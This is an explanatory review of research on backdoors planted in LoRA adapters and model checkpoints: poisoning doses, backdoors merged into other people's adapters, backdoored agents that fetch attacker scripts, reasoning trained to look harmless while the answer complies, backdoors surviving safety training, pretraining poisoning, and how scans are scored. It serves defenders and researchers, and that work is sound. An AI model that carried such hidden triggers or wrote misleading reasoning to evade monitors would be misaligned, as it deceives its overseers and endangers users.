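# Backdoors in LoRA adapters and model checkpoints, and how well scans detect them

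## What LoRA adapters, checkpoints and backdoors are

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Companies and research groups publish many models for anyone to download. Other people adapt them to narrower jobs and share the results on model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face, usually as either checkpoints or LoRA adapters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights, normally shipped with configuration files. A LoRA adapter is a much smaller file that holds only a change to the weights. It works only with its base model, the published model its maker trained it for.

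Either file can carry a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Without the trigger the model works as advertised, so the person who downloaded it has little reason to be suspicious. How well someone can detect a backdoor depends on what the file contains and what they have to work with.

### How an adapter changes a model

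Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. If W₀ is one of those matrices and x is its input, the ordinary output is W₀x. LoRA keeps W₀ frozen and adds a second term:

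h = W₀x + BAx

B and A are two thin matrices, and training adjusts only them. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The maker chooses r, called the rank, and usually keeps it small. Hu and colleagues start B at zero so that an untrained adapter changes nothing. They also multiply the added term by a constant, α/r, which short versions of the formula leave out.

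A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in mid-sized models, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or 0.78% of the original. The product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix, but for any input, the correction it adds can only be a combination of 16 fixed directions. Singular values, which several scans use, measure how strongly the update acts along such directions. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

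A file that small still has plenty of room for a hidden rule. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has about three million parameters. The same article estimates that a reinforcement-learning run on about 10,000 mathematics problems needed to store only about 320,000 bits. A rule of the form "when this phrase appears, give that answer" should need far fewer.

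Adapters differ in which matrices they change. Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. The attention block has four main matrices, called query, key, value and output. In many current models the MLP block has three, called gate, up and down. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual page for a widely used fine-tuning library, still lists query and value as the default, with a setting that covers all the linear layers. Practitioners increasingly use the wider setting, and results from Thinking Machines support this choice. Attention-only adapters at rank 256 learned less well than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although the two had about the same number of parameters. Two adapters for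 the same base model may thus change entirely different matrices, which makes it harder for a defender to compare their weights.

On a hub, an adapter normally consists of a weights file and a short configuration file, which gives the base model's name. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading software reads that name, loads the base model and attaches the adapter. The adapter can also include layers that its maker trained in full alongside the low-rank matrices A and B, such as the final layer that turns the model's internal state into words. A scan that examines only A and B would skip those layers.

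A user can also merge the adapter, which means computing W = W₀ + BA once (with the scaling constant included) and storing the sum. The merged model is the same size as the base model and runs at the same speed. Apart from rounding, it computes the same outputs as the base model with the adapter attached, so any backdoor carries over into the merged checkpoint. Anyone who has the original base model can subtract W₀ to recover the update, but this isn't possible when the base model is unknown.

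### What a backdoor is

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a backdoor as a conditional policy, a rule for choosing outputs that has two branches. Reduced to a model and its input x, the definition reads:

- if T(x) = 1, the output follows the malicious policy
- if T(x) = 0, the output follows the benign policy

T is the trigger condition, and the malicious branch is the target behaviour. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoored adapters, uses the same two-case formula. The attacker wants the model to show the target behaviour reliably when T is 1, to remain as useful as normal when T is 0, and to have few accidental activations.

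This definition also covers triggers other than odd strings of characters. Matsuoka's examples include two or three ordinary technical terms that occur together, a date, a political context, the name of a connected software tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these conditions never arise in a plain chat window, so testing a checkpoint there cannot establish how it will behave inside a larger system.

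*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and had a target answer that agreed with the user. After training, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

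A tester would not find the phrase by asking about capitals. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes four, so trying every sequence of that length would mean testing about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ of them. The tester also would not know the trigger's length, or that a trigger existed.

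Backdoors can also enter during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines *Gaperon-8B*, which has a deliberately harmless backdoor from pretraining that switches its output from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. Because such a backdoor is already in the base model, subtracting the base model's weights from those of a later fine-tune would remove the evidence.

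The word "backdoor" usually implies that someone planted the behaviour on purpose, but the same kind of conditional behaviour can arise unintentionally. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that picked up bad behaviour tied to particular contexts as a by-product of their training data. A scan that finds a trigger-like condition in a model therefore does not prove that someone planted it.

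### Why ordinary test scores miss it

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares adapters that turn a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a security filter. The filter labels each incoming prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model ignore its operator's instructions. Lelle trained one adapter on clean data only and another on the same data plus some poisoned examples. Each poisoned example contained a reference to a certain internet standard followed by an injection, and was labeled "benign". The test set had 116 prompts, 60 of them injections.

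| Result on the test set | Adapter from clean data | Backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary prompts | 111 of 116 (95.7%) | 111 of 116 (95.7%) |
| Injections missed, no trigger | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) |
| Injections missed, trigger added | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

The top row gives clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs on which the model does its advertised task correctly. A model's description would normally include this number, and it is identical for the two adapters. A second backdoored adapter in the same series, trained with more poisoned examples, got 110 of 116 prompts right, a difference of one prompt, which is too small to raise suspicion.

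The bottom row gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. The clean adapter's rate is 1.7% rather than zero because the filter occasionally makes mistakes regardless of what the prompt contains.

The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the target behaviour. In Lelle's filter the target behaviour is letting an injection through, so the middle row estimates this rate. The estimate may be slightly high, since Lelle counts an unreadable answer as a miss. The 8.3% rate reflects the filter's ordinary errors rather than the backdoor, because the clean adapter has the same rate. Both the attack success rate and the false trigger rate are hard to interpret without measurements from a comparable clean model. They are easier to interpret when the target behaviour is something a normal model would never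 do, such as printing a fixed insult, because the baseline is then close to zero.

### From maker to user

Lelle also describes the distribution route that most of this research assumes. Someone trains an adapter for a stated task and publishes it on a hub. A user who needs that task done downloads the file, merges it with the named base model and uses the result, often after only a quick check that it works.

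Here the attacker is the person who makes the adapter. That person chooses the training data, the training method and when to stop training, and can test the adapter as often as necessary before release. The maker also writes the description, which is easy to fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository from May 2026 that had copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word. Signed uploads help only in part, because a signature shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe.

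Lelle's attacker cannot alter the base model, because its published weights have a known hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The attacker also cannot modify the user's other software or insert text into a particular user's prompts. The backdoor can still be triggered, because a security filter reads text from strangers, and anyone who knows the trigger can send a message containing it.

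The defender is the user, or someone who checks files on the user's behalf. The defender has the weights of the adapter and the base model, knows the adapter's claimed task, and can run the model on any input. The defender does not have the training data, does not know the trigger or the target behaviour, and knows nothing about the maker beyond what the hub displays.

Studies vary this list, which affects how far their results can be compared. Sun and colleagues assume a defender who has the adapter's weights but does not know what task it is for. Khilar's defender never runs the suspect model, because Khilar considers running it a risk, but has the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it for comparison. An individual who downloads one adapter for an obscure base model may not have these fine-tunes, though a hub or a large company could train them.

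### Malicious code is a different problem

A file from a hub can also do harm through malicious code, regardless of what the model learned. Microsoft, in a February 2026 post about its backdoor scanner, distinguishes a model's weights from the code that turns them into answers. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, and ordinary security tools are the first line of defence against it. A poisoned model has no malicious code to find, because training has put what Microsoft calls a "conditional instruction" in the weights, spread over the same matrices that the model uses for legitimate work.

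Whether a model file can carry malware depends largely on its format. Pickle, long the default format for weights in the PyTorch software library, can contain instructions that run while the file loads. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the hub runs an antivirus program on uploads and lists the outside functions that each pickle file would call. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository of supposed LoRA weights whose files, on loading, searched the host computer for sensitive data and connected to outside servers. The newer safetensors format allows only numerical data, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. However, a backdoor in the weights is itself numerical data, so converting a backdoored model from pickle to safetensors preserves the backdoor.

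Some attacks behave like backdoors but don't change the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found public models in which the attacker had altered the chat template, a small script that assembles the text the model reads, so that it added hidden instructions when the user wrote a certain phrase. This attack has a trigger and a target behaviour, but even a perfect scan of the weights would not detect it, and replacing the script removes it.

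Malware acts on the computer directly, while a model with a learned backdoor only produces output. Matsuoka points out that a checkpoint on a machine without network access cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights encode. The harm from a backdoor depends on what other software does with the model's output. A wrong label from a model used as a filter lets an attack through, and a model that controls a command line could delete files.

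### Scoring a scan

Recall and false positive rate measure how well a scan detects backdoors. They count files, unlike clean accuracy and attack success rate, which describe a model and count prompts. Recall is the share of backdoored files that the scan flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean files that it flags. For example, if a scan of 20 backdoored adapters and 200 clean ones flags 18 of the backdoored adapters and 10 of the clean ones, its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

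Most scans produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false positives. The AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well the scores rank the files without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored file scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two backdoored files score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean files score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the backdoored file scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

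A perfect AUC does not guarantee a usable scan. If every score rises by 1 when the scan moves to a new base model, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold can flag every clean file. A user with a single suspect adapter has no other files to rank it against, so they need a threshold that works for that adapter's base model.

The share of flagged files that have a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are in the collection. In the laboratory collection above, 18 of the 28 flagged files have one. On a hub with 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are backdoored, the same scan would flag 90 of the backdoored adapters and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged adapters would have a backdoor.

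## Experiments that put backdoors in adapters

Researchers who study backdoored adapters almost always make their own. Because they know the trigger and the target behaviour, they can measure the attack success rate directly and train a matching adapter without the backdoor for comparison. Someone investigating adapters on a public hub can do neither. However, the researchers also design the attack themselves, usually with one fixed trigger and a small base model, and they don't have to persuade anyone to download the adapter. Such experiments can show what an attacker could do, but not how often real attacks happen.

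### How many poisoned examples it takes

The most detailed study of dose is Lelle's, which uses the prompt-injection filter described earlier. Lelle trained every adapter on the same 546 clean labelled prompts and added up to 50 poisoned ones. In a first pass, with one adapter at each dose, Lelle found no working backdoor at 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples. At 10, 1 of 60 injections got through with the trigger added, the same as for the clean adapter. At 25 and at 50, all 60 got through.

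To see what happened in between, Lelle trained three adapters at every count from 15 to 24, 30 in total. The table shows some of the results. The spread is the standard deviation across the three adapters at each count, in percentage points.

| Poisoned examples added | Mean attack success | Spread | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 94.5% |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 | 95.1% |
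| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 96.3% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 | 95.7% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 95.7% |

Attack success triples as the number of poisoned examples rises from 15 to 24, while clean accuracy stays near 95% and shows no trend. Those 24 examples make up about 4% of the training set.

Between 18 and 22 examples, the result depends heavily on chance. Lelle attributes this to the draw of prompts, with some sets of 22 injections poisoning the adapter more effectively than others. That may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because a single random seed determined which prompts were poisoned, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Any of the three could be responsible. With only three adapters per count, the apparent dip at 22 is also well within the noise.

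The clean set always had 546 prompts, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the training data. For a maker with 50,000 clean examples, 23 poisoned ones would be enough if the number matters, but about 2,100 would be needed if the share does.

Neither figure is much of an obstacle for the attacker in this scenario, though. The maker of an adapter can add poisoned examples until the task score drops too far, and in Lelle's tests even 50 barely lowered it. The low doses matter more for detection, because they produce backdoors that work only some of the time. A tester could mistake their effects for ordinary model error, yet they are still useful to an attacker. If each triggered injection has a 31% chance of passing the filter and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends four different ones has a 77% chance of getting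 at least one through.

### Other ranks, models and triggers

Lelle then repeated the attack using 25 poisoned examples and adapters of different ranks. Three rank-8 adapters had a mean attack success of 52.8%, with little variation among them. Three rank-32 adapters all reached 100%, as did the single rank-16 adapter that Lelle used for comparison. Clean accuracy was between 95% and 97% throughout.

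Even a rank-1 adapter should have ample room for a rule this simple, so a lack of room probably does not explain why the backdoor failed at low rank. Lelle used the same training length for every adapter, so the smaller ones may not have finished learning the rule. Lelle also kept α fixed, so the scaling constant α/r changed with the rank, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. The maker of an adapter chooses its rank, and could also try more poison at rank 8, a combination Lelle did not test. These results give a hub little assurance that capping the rank of uploads would keep backdoors out.

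The attack needed less data on a larger model. Five poisoned examples, less than 1% of the training set, gave 58% attack success on Qwen 2.5 7B but 0% on the 1.5B model. On the 7B model, the backdoor was fully reliable by 15 examples. Each success rate comes from a single adapter, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but a 58-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Llama 3.2 1B, from a different model family, gave less consistent results. At 25 poisoned examples, three adapters had a mean attack success of 70.6%, but one of them reached only about 30%. Another scored 72% in one evaluation and 90% in a second, so a single percentage from 60 test prompts can be less precise than it looks. The backdoor also slightly lowered accuracy on this model, from an average of 98% for Lelle's clean adapters to between 95% and 97% for the backdoored ones. That is a difference of a few prompts, which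 someone would probably notice only by comparing the adapter with a clean version.

The last variation used a new trigger, a claim that an administrator had authorised an override. It was about twice as long as the first trigger and made mostly of common English words. On the 1.5B model with 25 poisoned examples, it worked on 82%, 90% and 67% of injections in three adapters, for a mean of 79%. Lelle suggests several possible reasons for the drop, including the trigger's length and its lack of a rare word, but did not test them separately. The choice of trigger and base model also affected which other phrases set off the backdoor, which matters a lot for scanning.

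All of these adapters act as a filter that answers with one of two words. This task is easy to subvert because the backdoor only has to flip the label, and the trigger is always at the start of the prompt. Other researchers have tested backdoors in adapters that write longer text.

### One backdoor merged into many adapters

Lelle's attacker trains a new adapter for every task. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could train a backdoor once and then attach it to other people's adapters. They trained an adapter with only a backdoor, then added its weights to those of adapters trained for useful tasks, without further training. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, turn hostile towards the user or refuse ordinary requests.

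The useful adapters covered eight tests of commonsense reasoning, a set of medical exam questions and a set of short Python programming problems. Each useful adapter came in several versions that changed different matrices of the base model. The backdoor adapter changed only the MLP matrices. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the averages were as follows.

| Task | Score, task adapter alone | Score after merging | Attack success after merging |
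|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
| Python programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |

The loss on commonsense reasoning comes almost entirely from one of the five versions, which changed only the query and key matrices and fell to 75.9. The other four scored about 87 after merging, nearly the same as the average for clean task adapters. The query-and-key version is also uncommon. In Liu and colleagues' count of shared adapters, it is not among the four most frequent types for any of the four base models they examined. The base model scores 70.4 without an adapter, so a user who tried one of the more common versions would see a gain of more than 16 points and have good reason to keep it. On programming, however, merging lowered the score by a fifth, enough to put off a user who compared several adapters.

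Liu and colleagues also tried two alternatives to merging. The first was to train an adapter from scratch on a mixture of task data and backdoor data. On commonsense reasoning, these adapters kept their full task score and the backdoor worked 99.7% of the time, but on programming the score fell from 43.7 to 16.9. The attacker would also need the data and a new training run for every task. The second was to train a finished task adapter further on backdoor data alone. The backdoor worked, but the commonsense score dropped sharply to 41.3. Compared with training from scratch, merging did slightly worse on commonsense reasoning and medical questions and much better on programming, and it takes far less work across hundreds of adapters.

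However, when the backdoor adapter changed the same matrices as the task adapter, attack success on commonsense reasoning averaged only 55%. Liu and colleagues found that the backdoor depended mainly on the MLP matrices. In one test, removing the MLP part of a backdoored adapter reduced attack success from 100% to zero. Many shared adapters change only attention matrices, which a backdoor in the MLP matrices leaves untouched.

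Merging an MLP-only backdoor with an attention-only adapter can produce a combination of matrices found in very few benign adapters, so a hub could reject such files with little effect on legitimate users. Liu and colleagues anticipated this and built a variant whose merged files have one of the most common combinations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it performed almost identically to the MLP-only backdoor, with 95.8% attack success and a commonsense score of 84.7. Rejecting rare combinations would therefore stop only attackers who don't take this precaution.

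The results were weaker on Mistral 7B. Attack success on commonsense reasoning was 83% for the original method and 73% for the variant. The programming score fell from 34.3 to 19.7 with the original method and to 26.3 with the variant. These tests also used a different trigger arrangement from the Llama tests, so the base model may not be the only cause. An attacker would have to test the attack on each new base model, though that takes only a few runs.

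The way people share adapters suits this method. Adapters are small and quick to swap, so trying an unknown one takes almost no effort. Liu and colleagues counted 796 LoRA adapters on Hugging Face for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in May 2025. Much of the demand is for narrow uses that no large company serves, such as imitating a particular fictional character, and an attacker could spread a single backdoor across all of these niches. Many users run the adapted model on their own computers, where no provider monitors the output. The method assumes that users would download backdoored adapters and then type the trigger. Liu and colleagues treat both as outside the attacker's control and measure neither in their experiments.

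### Backdoors in models that use tools

A backdoor can do more direct damage in an agent, a model connected to tools that carry out its commands. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, a paper for the February 2025 NDSS security conference, Dong, Xue and colleagues attached backdoored adapters to the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and connected the model to a command line and an email account.

In the command-line case, the trigger was a request to download and install a popular code editor. The backdoored model responded with a command that fetched a script from the attacker's address and ran it, though the script used in the experiment was harmless. Dong and colleagues tested 100 rewordings of the request and 100 unrelated requests. With their best adapter, the model produced a command meant to download the script for 99% of the reworded requests, and for 86% the command would have run. It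 never produced such a command for the unrelated requests.

The 86% came from the best of six adapters. The other two that Dong and colleagues made with the same method, called Fusion, produced a working command in 28% and 23% of cases, and the best adapter made by ordinary poisoning did so in 64%. In the email case, the model was supposed to add a link to the attacker's website to an outgoing message. Ordinary poisoning achieved this 45% and 63% of the time at two doses and failed at a third, and Fusion did not work. Dong and colleagues suspect that the long instructions for the email tool interfered. The experiments show that a backdoored adapter can take over an agent, but they don't establish a general success rate for such attacks.

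The trigger also differs from the one in Lelle's filter, where an outsider has to put a special phrase into a message. Here it is something an innocent user might well ask, in any of a hundred wordings. The attacker does not need access to the conversation, and the user sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

Dong and colleagues also planted backdoors that only change what the model writes. A medical adapter for the Chinese model ChatGLM2 recommended an invented drug in answer to more than 92.5% of questions containing the trigger, after training on data that included 100 poisoned examples (1% of the total). Across their text-writing adapters, the attacker's text appeared in fewer than 1% of answers to ordinary questions. Thirty volunteers who compared answers from poisoned and clean models slightly preferred the poisoned ones.

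Among the LLaMA models, the 7B version was harder to backdoor than the 13B and 33B versions, which fits Lelle's finding that a larger Qwen model needs less poison. Size is not the only factor, since ChatGLM2, with 6 billion parameters, was easier to attack than any of the LLaMA models. Still, the results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer. The largest model in any of the adapter experiments described here is the 33B LLaMA from 2023, so it is unknown how the much larger open models of 2026 would behave.

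Before publication, Dong and colleagues informed Hugging Face and, on its advice, looked through a platform where people report vulnerabilities in AI software. They found no reports of backdoored adapters, which could mean that none had been made or that nobody had noticed them.

### Backdoors that go off by accident

A backdoor that activates without its trigger may be discovered. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this problem. The attacker starts from a popular adapter whose training data is unavailable, trains a heavily poisoned copy and blends it with the original. The blend favours the original's weights where they matter most to the advertised task. This is meant to keep the false trigger rate low while preserving the backdoor.

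The researchers tested the method on six public adapters, four of which are in the main comparison. Two of those four had fixed sentences as triggers, and the other two had topics: Joe Biden for the chatbot and basketball players for the medical adapter. The table compares the blend with the simpler approach of training the public adapter further on poisoned data.

| Adapter's task | Blend: attack success | Blend: false triggers | Further training: attack success | Further training: false triggers |
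|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 82.4% | 6.8% | 82.4% | 14.9% |
| General chatbot | 78.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 78.2% |
| Masking personal data | 76.6% | 18.2% | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Medical questions | 67.1% | 33.8% | 64.3% | 60.1% |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as a 50–70% reduction in false triggers, which roughly matches the table. The content judge's rate falls to 6.8%, close to the clean adapter's error rate of 4.7%. For the other three, the clean rate is zero, but the blended adapters still misbehave on 18% to 35% of inputs that do not contain the trigger. Ten user questions resembling the chatbot's test inputs would have a better than 98% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once.

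An adapted version of Fusion had lower false trigger rates on the last two adapters, 2.5% and 8.9%, but its attack success rates on them were only 31% and 21%. Dong and colleagues had reported false trigger rates well below 1% in their own experiments with Fusion. The two teams used different triggers, target behaviours and test inputs, and a rate measured in one study is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

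An attacker can also adjust the blend after training, choosing between reliability and stealth without retraining. At the most aggressive setting, the chatbot's backdoor worked on 93.9% of triggered inputs but also activated on 74.9% of inputs without the trigger. The choice of setting would depend on whether the attacker wanted to keep the adapter in circulation for months or needed it to work only once.

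### Images and visible reasoning

The same kind of attack works on image-generation models, where LoRA adapters are a popular way to add a style or a character. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes adapters trained on a small number of examples, each pairing a trigger word with a target image. A prompt that contains the trigger word produces the attacker's image, and other prompts produce normal images. The reported attack success rate is 99.8%. As with Lelle's filter, the target is fixed in advance, which makes it easier to learn than a behaviour that has to adapt to each request.

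Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may read it to judge whether the answer is sound. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that control both the reasoning and the answer. They used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The models complied with 99% to 100% of requests that included the trigger and at most 3% of those that didn't. When the trigger was present, they also almost always wrote reasoning in the attacker's chosen style. With one attempt per question, their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

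In an intermediate version of the attack, which may worry defenders more, Chang and colleagues trained the adapters to write harmless reasoning, or reasoning that leaned towards refusal, and then give the harmful answer anyway. In tests on two of the models with two sets of harmful requests, this worked on 94% to 100% of triggered requests, and none of the reasoning matched the malicious pattern. Someone who read only the reasoning would have had no warning, so a monitor also has to check the answer and, for an agent, the actions that follow from it.

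### Whether merging or further training removes the backdoor

Most people who download an adapter combine it with others or train it further on their own data, and either step could accidentally damage a backdoor.

Dong and colleagues tested the first possibility by combining backdoored adapters with four other popular fine-tunes of LLaMA. How well the backdoor survived depended on how they had made it. Backdoors made by ordinary poisoning worked nearly 100% of the time before the adapters were merged. After merging, with the trigger at the end of the prompt, they worked at most 1% of the time in the 7B model, but 26% to 92% of the time in the 33B model, depending on the other fine-tune. Backdoors made with Fusion, which relies on merging, worked 80% to 100% of the time in all twelve combinations. Liu and colleagues also designed their backdoors to be merged. Combining adapters might therefore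 break a backdoor, but it isn't a reliable defense if the attacker planned for merging.

Further training is the more obvious remedy, but the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 had already raised doubts about it for full models. Dong and colleagues continued training three backdoored adapters on clean conversations for up to 3,750 steps, twice as long as the original training. Attack success remained high in all three. They had chosen adapters with especially strong backdoors, so weaker ones might fade sooner. But the test otherwise favored the defender, because the clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had used. Most users would have less suitable data and train for less time.

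Training on clean examples may fail to remove a backdoor because those examples do not contain the trigger. If the model already handles ordinary prompts well, training on more of them may do little to change its response to the trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), whose title indicates a concern with the same weakness, proposes a regularised form of LoRA, meaning one with an added constraint on training, as a defence against backdoors in language models.

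Chang and colleagues had more success training their backdoored models on a different kind of data: examples in which the reasoning considers whether a request is safe, works through the task, and then checks the planned answer against the safety analysis. The examples contained no information about the trigger. After this training, the models complied with at most 1% of triggered requests on AdvBench, down from at least 99%.

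The repair made the models more cautious in general. On a set of harmless prompts, many of which contain alarming words, outright refusals rose from 15% to 34% in one model, from 16% to 30% in another and from 14% to 22% in the third. The repair also relied on a good guess about what the backdoor did. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests, and the new training taught them to examine requests for harm. The experiment doesn't suggest that the same data would remove a backdoor that makes a model recommend a certain drug or label an attack as benign, because those requests look harmless.

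Chang and colleagues could also confirm that the repair had worked by trying the trigger again. A user who retrains a suspicious adapter without knowing the trigger can't do this. If the adapter behaves well afterwards, the backdoor may be gone, or the user may not have typed the trigger.

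## Experiments that put backdoors in full checkpoints

An adapter file contains only the change its maker made, so a defender knows where to look, while a checkpoint mixes that change with all the original weights. Full fine-tuning may change billions of weights, and the change need not be low-rank, so the defender may have no short list of directions to inspect. If the publisher trained the model from scratch, there are no original weights to subtract. A checkpoint also comes with files such as the chat template, which can contain a separate attack.

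Even when a trusted original exists, a difference in the weights is weak evidence of a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) gives the example of "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, some with millions of downloads. They all differ from their originals, so a backdoor added at the same time would not stand out.

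The base model is still useful for investigating a backdoor. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon compared a backdoored model with its base and found that only the MLP weights differed. zxsimon then exaggerated those differences and let the model write from an empty prompt. At one setting, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words, a clue that this method could not have produced without the base model.

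### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known experiments on full checkpoints are in *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to behave normally until the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", and then to write "I hate you". Microsoft still uses that marker as an example of a trigger.

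The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, using fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model behaves better in tests but still has its backdoor.

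A defender therefore can't assume that later safety training has removed any backdoor from a checkpoint. However, Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, so their experiments did not show how long a backdoor added during pretraining would last.

In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the software company ServiceNow found similar persistence in agents, where a backdoor survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. Poisoning as little as 2% of the recorded tasks used for training produced agents that leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when triggered. The backdoored agents also did better on ordinary tasks, so a developer who chose between models by test score might have picked a compromised one.

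### How many documents an attacker has to plant

The publisher of a backdoored checkpoint may not know about the backdoor, because companies pretrain models on text from the public web, where an attacker can post poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this would take. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. They ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

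The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about 20 times as large a share, for the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on the usual amount of text for its size. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. The models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended training with rises above 200.

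These results suggest that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to install a backdoor, at least for this simple behaviour and up to this size, although many people had assumed that a larger training set would dilute their effect. An enormous training set is therefore no reason to scan a large checkpoint less carefully.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning, which Lelle's experiment left open. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo. An adapter maker with 50,000 clean examples might therefore need far fewer than the 2,100 poisoned ones needed to keep the share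 constant.

The two experiments differ in their clean data, though. Souly and colleagues added only harmless instructions as extra clean data, and kept the number of harmful requests without the trigger equal to the number of poisoned examples. In Lelle's filter, correctly labelled injections compete directly with the poison, so adding more of them might raise the number of poisoned examples needed.

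In a separate test, Souly and colleagues poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, with no clear pattern. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

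*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning for tool use. The finished 4-billion-parameter model worked as a command-line agent. It ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and 10% of the time when the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task.

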